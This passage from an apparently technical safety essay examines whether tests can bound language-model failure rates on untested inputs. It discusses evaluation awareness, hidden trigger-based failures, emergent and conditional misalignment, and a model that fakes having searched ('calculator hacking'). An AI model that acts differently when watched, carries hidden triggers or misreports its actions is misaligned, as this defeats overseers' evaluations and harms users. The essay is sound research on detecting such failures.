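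Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and suspect the main cause was the different software they used to generate replies. If so, the error was a failure of consistency, and a more representative set of conversations would not have fixed it.

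The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Past conversations also can't show what people will ask a new model with new abilities. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Do trained models resemble the worst case?

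The lower bounds apply to the least favourable model that fits the test results, and Srivastava concedes they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for checking for a cryptographic key, so someone would have to add such a trigger on purpose. A model that recognises a test may also not behave much differently. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding remarks about evaluation to the reasoning of several open-weight models, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

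This is a good reply to the cryptographic result, but a weaker one to the bound for random testing. That bound requires no secret key, only a feature that is rare in tests and common in use. The absence of test-like formatting is such a feature, and models already encode something like it. In six models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the models' internal activity to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7.

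This ability also seems to increase with scale and training. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting evaluations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between the early and late stages of one training run.

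Evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues describe one experiment in which manipulating this awareness changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly. OpenAI writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. None of these differences is close to that of a model that fails on half of all real inputs and almost never in tests, but a much smaller difference could still matter.

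A developer can also reply that such models are rare. Suppose that one trained model in a thousand has the trigger from the earlier example and that the rest never fail. Before any tests, the expected failure rate in use is 0.05%. If a model passes 100,000 random tests, the probability that it has the trigger falls from 0.1% to 0.09%, and the expected failure rate falls to about 0.045%. The developer may be right to feel reassured, but almost entirely because of the assumption that only one model in a thousand has the trigger. Evidence for that assumption would have to come from something other than these tests, such as the model's weights or how the developer trained it.

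## Assumptions about trained models that could stand in for coverage

A developer has a model's weights, which determine how it responds to every possible input, and the training records, which show where those weights came from. A doctor has no equivalent information about a patient. Either the weights or the records could support an extrapolation assumption.

Five such assumptions have research behind them. A network's outputs might change only gradually as its inputs change. Its worst failures might grow at a steady rate with the number of inputs. Its answers far from the training data might follow a known pattern. The network might treat new inputs like familiar ones when their internal representations are similar. Training might favour simple functions.

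The earlier model that fails on 2% of tested inputs and on every uncovered input has an overall failure rate θ of 0.118. We call it the hidden-failure model. It helps to check whether each assumption excludes this model.

### A limit on sensitivity computed from the weights

Let f(x) be the list of numbers that a network outputs for input x. The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

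‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Analysts of patient data have to assume a value of L, but a developer could calculate one from the weights, and it would hold as surely for untested inputs as for tested ones. The hidden-failure model's failure rate has a slope of 4.9 beyond the tested inputs, so a proven limit below 4.9 on the failure rate's slope would rule that model out.

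An upper limit on L is easy to find. Most layers in a simple network multiply their input by a matrix and then apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never increases distances, and a matrix stretches them by at most a factor called its spectral norm. L therefore can't exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms, but this product can be far above the true L. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). Each step can stretch distances a thousandfold, so the product is a million. But y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true L is 0.

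Finding the exact constant is much harder. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always come close to the right answer. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that going through them one by one is essentially the best general method. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons can have nearly 20 trillion pieces with 10 inputs, and more than 10²⁰ with 20 inputs.

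These results concern the hardest networks, so a particular network may be easier. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues calculated a product of 26.8. Rescaling the layers lowered this limit to 21.9 in half a minute, while a more sophisticated method lowered it to 17.9 in just under five minutes. But they also cite earlier experiments in which the product was too high by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

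Developers can also build the limit into training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). They had to modify the standard design because ordinary self-attention, which combines information from different words, has no finite Lipschitz constant. With a limit of 10, a model with 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a limit of 10²⁶⁴.

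The model with the enormous limit is probably much less extreme in practice than the limit suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens (words or parts of words), its largest internal activation was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480. But the researchers measured this only on inputs they ran, so, like any other test, it doesn't establish how the model behaves on other inputs.

Even a tight limit would be little use without a sensible way to measure the distance between texts. A developer can calculate the distance between two prompts from the vectors a language model assigns to their tokens, but this puts "Take two tablets" close to "Take ten tablets" and may put a Welsh translation of either far from the original. Counting changed words has the same problem. A better measure would put two prompts close together when the model should treat them alike and actually does, but a developer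 who could construct that measure would already know how the model behaves on uncovered inputs.

Sensitivity limits work better for small changes to images, where distance has a clearer meaning. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate. The one with a limit of 15 kept more of its accuracy under small changes chosen to cause errors than the one with a limit of 7,619. Uncovered inputs usually differ from tested ones by much more than these small changes.

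L limits how fast the model's answers change, but the right answer can change abruptly. For example, a model that gives every question the same answer has an L of zero, but if two tablets are a safe dose and ten are not, it will be wrong about one of them. To limit the failure rate, a developer must therefore also assume something about how quickly the right answers change.

### A regular tail of risk

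A model that never gives dangerous instructions in a thousand tests may still do so when millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures. They estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if no response in testing showed that behaviour.

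The method converts p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumes that, for high scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries with scores above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as queries become ten times rarer. If the line is straight, it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 2.25 at one in 10,000 and about 1.7 at one in 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is then 10⁻¹·⁷, about 2%.

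Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries designed to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a normal distribution.

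The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which seems large when 72% of the errors were below one. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% of errors must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be that far off.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, distinguish two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is that the tail stays straight, which excludes many common distributions, including the normal and lognormal. The second is that the test set includes the kinds of input that will score highest in use. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they note that they did not study shifts between the two.

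The second assumption can fail even without a shift. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a model a secret password and tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were highly effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none. A set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of an offensive first word for all eleven models.

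In one experiment, the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks, while later prompts came from the other families. The average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller dataset, so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, and it worked about as well when the test prompts were all mild. But this fine-tuning needs samples of the later prompts, so it can't help with inputs the developer can't obtain.

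The regular-tail assumption doesn't exclude the hidden-failure model. That model has the same tested scores as a model without hidden failures, so the forecasts for the two are identical. The assumption helps a developer predict results on many more inputs from the tested distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a narrower question, the chance of a rare harmful response to a single query. Its method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, and it can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. Ordinary sampling of 500 responses would have only a 5% chance of producing a harmful one.

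### A known default far from the training data

If networks always extrapolated in the same way, a developer could predict their answers to unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so its output must eventually follow a straight line in any fixed direction. In 2021, Keyulu Xu and colleagues found that the outputs of trained networks tend to become nearly linear soon after the inputs leave the range of the training data.

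*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports instead that predictions often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant tends to be close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of images from ten categories, that would be a probability of 10% for each category. The two findings agree only if the straight line is nearly flat, because a steep line would lead to increasingly extreme predictions.

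Taken as exact rules, these defaults exclude any function that behaves differently far from the data. But they describe what the network will predict, which may be wrong. Pfister and Bühlmann mention periodicity as another basis for extrapolation. A network trained on two years of daily temperatures might continue them in a straight line, when the right continuation repeats every year.

A constant answer is no better. If the ten-category classifier gave its constant prediction on every uncovered input, it would be wrong on about 90% of them. Setting m = 0.9 gives θ = 0.108, close to the hidden-failure model's 0.118, so the assumption implies hidden failures instead of ruling them out. The assumption would be reassuring if the default were harmless. For example, a developer might train a classifier with a "don't know" option and choose the penalties so that this is the best answer when the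 input carries no information. The model would then abstain without a separate filter, provided that uncovered inputs were unfamiliar enough to trigger the default.

It is less clear what the default would be for a language model. Developers first train the model to predict a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it to behave as an assistant. On inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, it might revert to its pre-trained behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned assistants on narrow sets of harmful answers, then compared the harmlessness of the assistants' answers to other questions with that of the original pre-trained models' answers. Across questions, the correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pre-trained model's behaviour accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

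### Familiar activity inside the network

Two prompts that look very different can produce similar activations, the numbers a network calculates between input and output. Let h(x) be the activations for input x. The assumption is that the failure rate depends on x only through h(x), and that uncovered inputs produce values of h that tested inputs also produced. This is the sufficient-summary condition for outcomes, with h(x) as the summary.

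Part of the condition is true by construction. Everything a network does after a given layer depends only on the activations there, so if two prompts produced identical activations for every token, the model would respond to both in the same way. That response may still be right for one prompt and wrong for the other, for instance if the network can't distinguish two Welsh words with different meanings. Exact matches are also very rare, so a developer has to rely on similar activations leading to similar behaviour, which again requires a limit on sensitivity.

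If the assumption held, it would rule out the hidden-failure model, because tested inputs with the same activations as the uncovered ones would have failed too, and the testers would have noticed.

Zhang and colleagues measured a new prompt's overlap with the training prompts, meaning how much of its activation lies in the directions along which the training prompts differ from one another. If the activation has a component of length 4 in those directions and one of length 3 at right angles to them, its total length is 5 and the overlap is 4/5 = 0.8. Using activations at the last token, they found that prompts with more overlap before fine-tuning changed more like the training prompts did. In a separate analysis, they used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless a model's answers would be afterwards, and explained 20–50% of the variation between questions.

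These results suggest that internal similarity influences how behaviour spreads, but at least half the variation remains unexplained. High overlap also doesn't rule out extrapolation, because an activation can be ten times as far from the average as any training prompt's and still have an overlap of 1 if it lies in the same directions.

Developers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as dishonesty from the activations. The probe helps with uncovered inputs only if it stays accurate on inputs unlike those its developers used. Srivastava's guarantee for testers with a probe requires them to know the probe's error rates. Suppose that half of all inputs in use trigger bad behaviour, and that the developer believes the probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the probe actually catches only half of the triggering inputs, and the 5% is correct,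 it will flag 27.5% of all inputs. After correcting for the supposed error rates, the developer will estimate that about 26% of inputs trigger the behaviour, rather than 50%.

Some internal features remain useful after a model changes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, broke GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and found one they call a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and was sometimes detectable before misalignment appeared in the model's answers. However, they selected the feature using some of the same models, so separating those models from aligned ones was not a fully independent test.

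*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took a direction associated with honesty from Llama-3.3-70B and applied it after fine-tuning had made the model misaligned. One way of applying it raised the model's score on an honesty test from 46% to 79%, which was above its score before fine-tuning, but reduced the share of misaligned answers only from 41% to 24%. The direction therefore still represented honesty after fine-tuning, but it did not account for all of the misalignment.

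Both studies changed the model but kept the kind of question much the same. A developer worried about coverage needs to know what happens when the questions change. Internal overlap may also be poor where it matters most, because activations can differ between evaluation prompts and real ones.

### A preference for simple functions

Many functions fit any given set of training data, and training produces one of them. A common hypothesis is that training favours simple functions. In a precise version of this hypothesis, the probability that training produces a particular function that fits the data is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits in the function's shortest description.

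A model that behaves well on one kind of input and badly on another needs a longer description than a model that treats all inputs alike. Under a simplicity prior, if describing the exception takes 10 extra bits, the model with the hidden failure is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely than the uniform one. This prior makes complicated functions improbable but doesn't rule them out, and the size of the effect depends on the description language. For example, if a network already has an internal feature for "this looks like a test", an exception based on that feature might need very few bits.

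Emergent misalignment is a useful test of this hypothesis. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code containing a security flaw the user had not requested. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions selected after the fact and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. A control model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.

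In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and the same eight questions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better alignment.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
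| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, so not all of their decline is due to the flaws in the code. Wang and colleagues found the same broad effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers during reinforcement learning.

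Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks learn general misalignment more easily than the narrow kind a developer might have expected, which is to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. They also varied the learning-rate schedule to try to steer training towards a narrower result. For the one model and dataset they tested, no schedule made the model clearly better aligned without worsening its fit to the training data.

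This supports the idea that training is more likely to produce some functions than others, but it weakens the safety argument. "Give harmful answers" may be simpler than "give harmful answers only to programming questions", so a bias towards simplicity can spread bad behaviour to inputs absent from the fine-tuning data. It may also spread good behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that their tests could detect.

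The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a version trained on secure code, using 240 prompts. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were consistently more misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have produced a model with at least 90% of the coding skill and no detectable misalignment. But that test covered only the 240 prompts. On adversarial prompts, one early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained version.

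Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how standard tests can miss the problem. They trained a model on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the eight questions both alone and with an instruction to format its answer as Python code, which resembles the insecure training examples.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, question alone | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, question alone | GPT-4.1, Python format |
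|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked GPT-4o only the plain questions would report a failure rate below 0.4%. If a tenth of the inputs in use included the Python instruction, the actual rate at the 20% mix would be between 2.2% and 2.6%. A short formatting instruction raised the rate from almost zero to more than a fifth, so the failure rate is unlikely to change gradually with the wording.

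Further training on harmless conversations reduced the problem but did not remove it. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times as often as without it. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and the fish recipes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

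These models are milder versions of the hidden-failure model. Nobody designed a trigger for GPT-4o's response to the Python instruction, but it isn't surprising that training produced one. When all the harmful examples look like code and all the harmless ones look like conversation, a rule that distinguishes them fits the data better than a uniform rule, even if the uniform rule is much simpler. All these experiments used deliberately harmful data in much larger proportions than a careful developer would accept, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary models.

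These experiments do suggest where to look for misbehaviour, since in most of them it appeared when prompts resembled the harmful training examples. A developer who can search the training data for bad examples can write test prompts that share their format and subject. This is harder when the prompts that trigger misbehaviour are only loosely connected to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction during training to account for unwanted behaviour, hoping the model would not repeat it elsewhere. In one case the instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and the training data gave answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After training, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters led some of the models to identify themselves as Hitler.

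### How the five compare

The assumptions differ in what a developer can check and in what they would justify if they held.

| Assumption | What a developer can check | What it would justify | Excludes the hidden-failure model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited sensitivity | A limit on outputs, proved from the weights | Bounds that widen with distance, given a suitable distance and limits on how right answers change | Only if the limit on the failure rate's slope is below 4.9 |
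| Regular tail | Forecasts against a larger sample from the same distribution | A forecast of the worst result from many more inputs of the tested kinds | No |
| Known default | Outputs on kinds of input withheld from training | A prediction of the answer, which may be wrong | Only if the default is correct or harmless |
| Internal overlap | Whether new inputs produce familiar activations | Applying tested failure rates to inputs that match | Yes, for inputs that match |
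| Simple functions | How often similar training runs produce hidden failures | A lower probability of hidden failures | No, but makes it less likely |

The assumption of a regular tail is the easiest to test, because a developer can compare the forecast with a larger sample, but it doesn't justify any claim about m, the failure rate on uncovered inputs. A proven limit on sensitivity would justify the most, because the developer wouldn't have to guess how the model behaves on those inputs. But a limit on the failure rate's slope narrows the worst-case interval only if the limit is below 4.9, and the limit for the transformer that matched ordinary accuracy was 10²⁶⁴.

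A preference for simple functions changes the probability that training produces a hidden-failure model. Suppose the model is either a hidden-failure model, with probability w, or one that fails on 2% of all inputs. The expected value of θ is then 0.02 + 0.098w, which is about 0.0201 if w is 0.001 and 0.030 if w is 0.1. Estimating w would take many training runs similar to the developer's own, with tests on inputs that the original tests left out.

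A developer can measure internal overlap on real inputs without grading the model's answers. Suppose four-fifths of the uncovered inputs produce activations similar to those from tested inputs, and the developer assumes that these fail at the tested rate of 0.02. The uncovered share then falls from 10% to 2%, and θ lies in [0.0196, 0.0396]. The system could also abstain on the remaining 2%. The narrower interval depends on the assumption that inputs with similar activations fail equally often, which the developer can check only by grading answers to some of the uncovered inputs.
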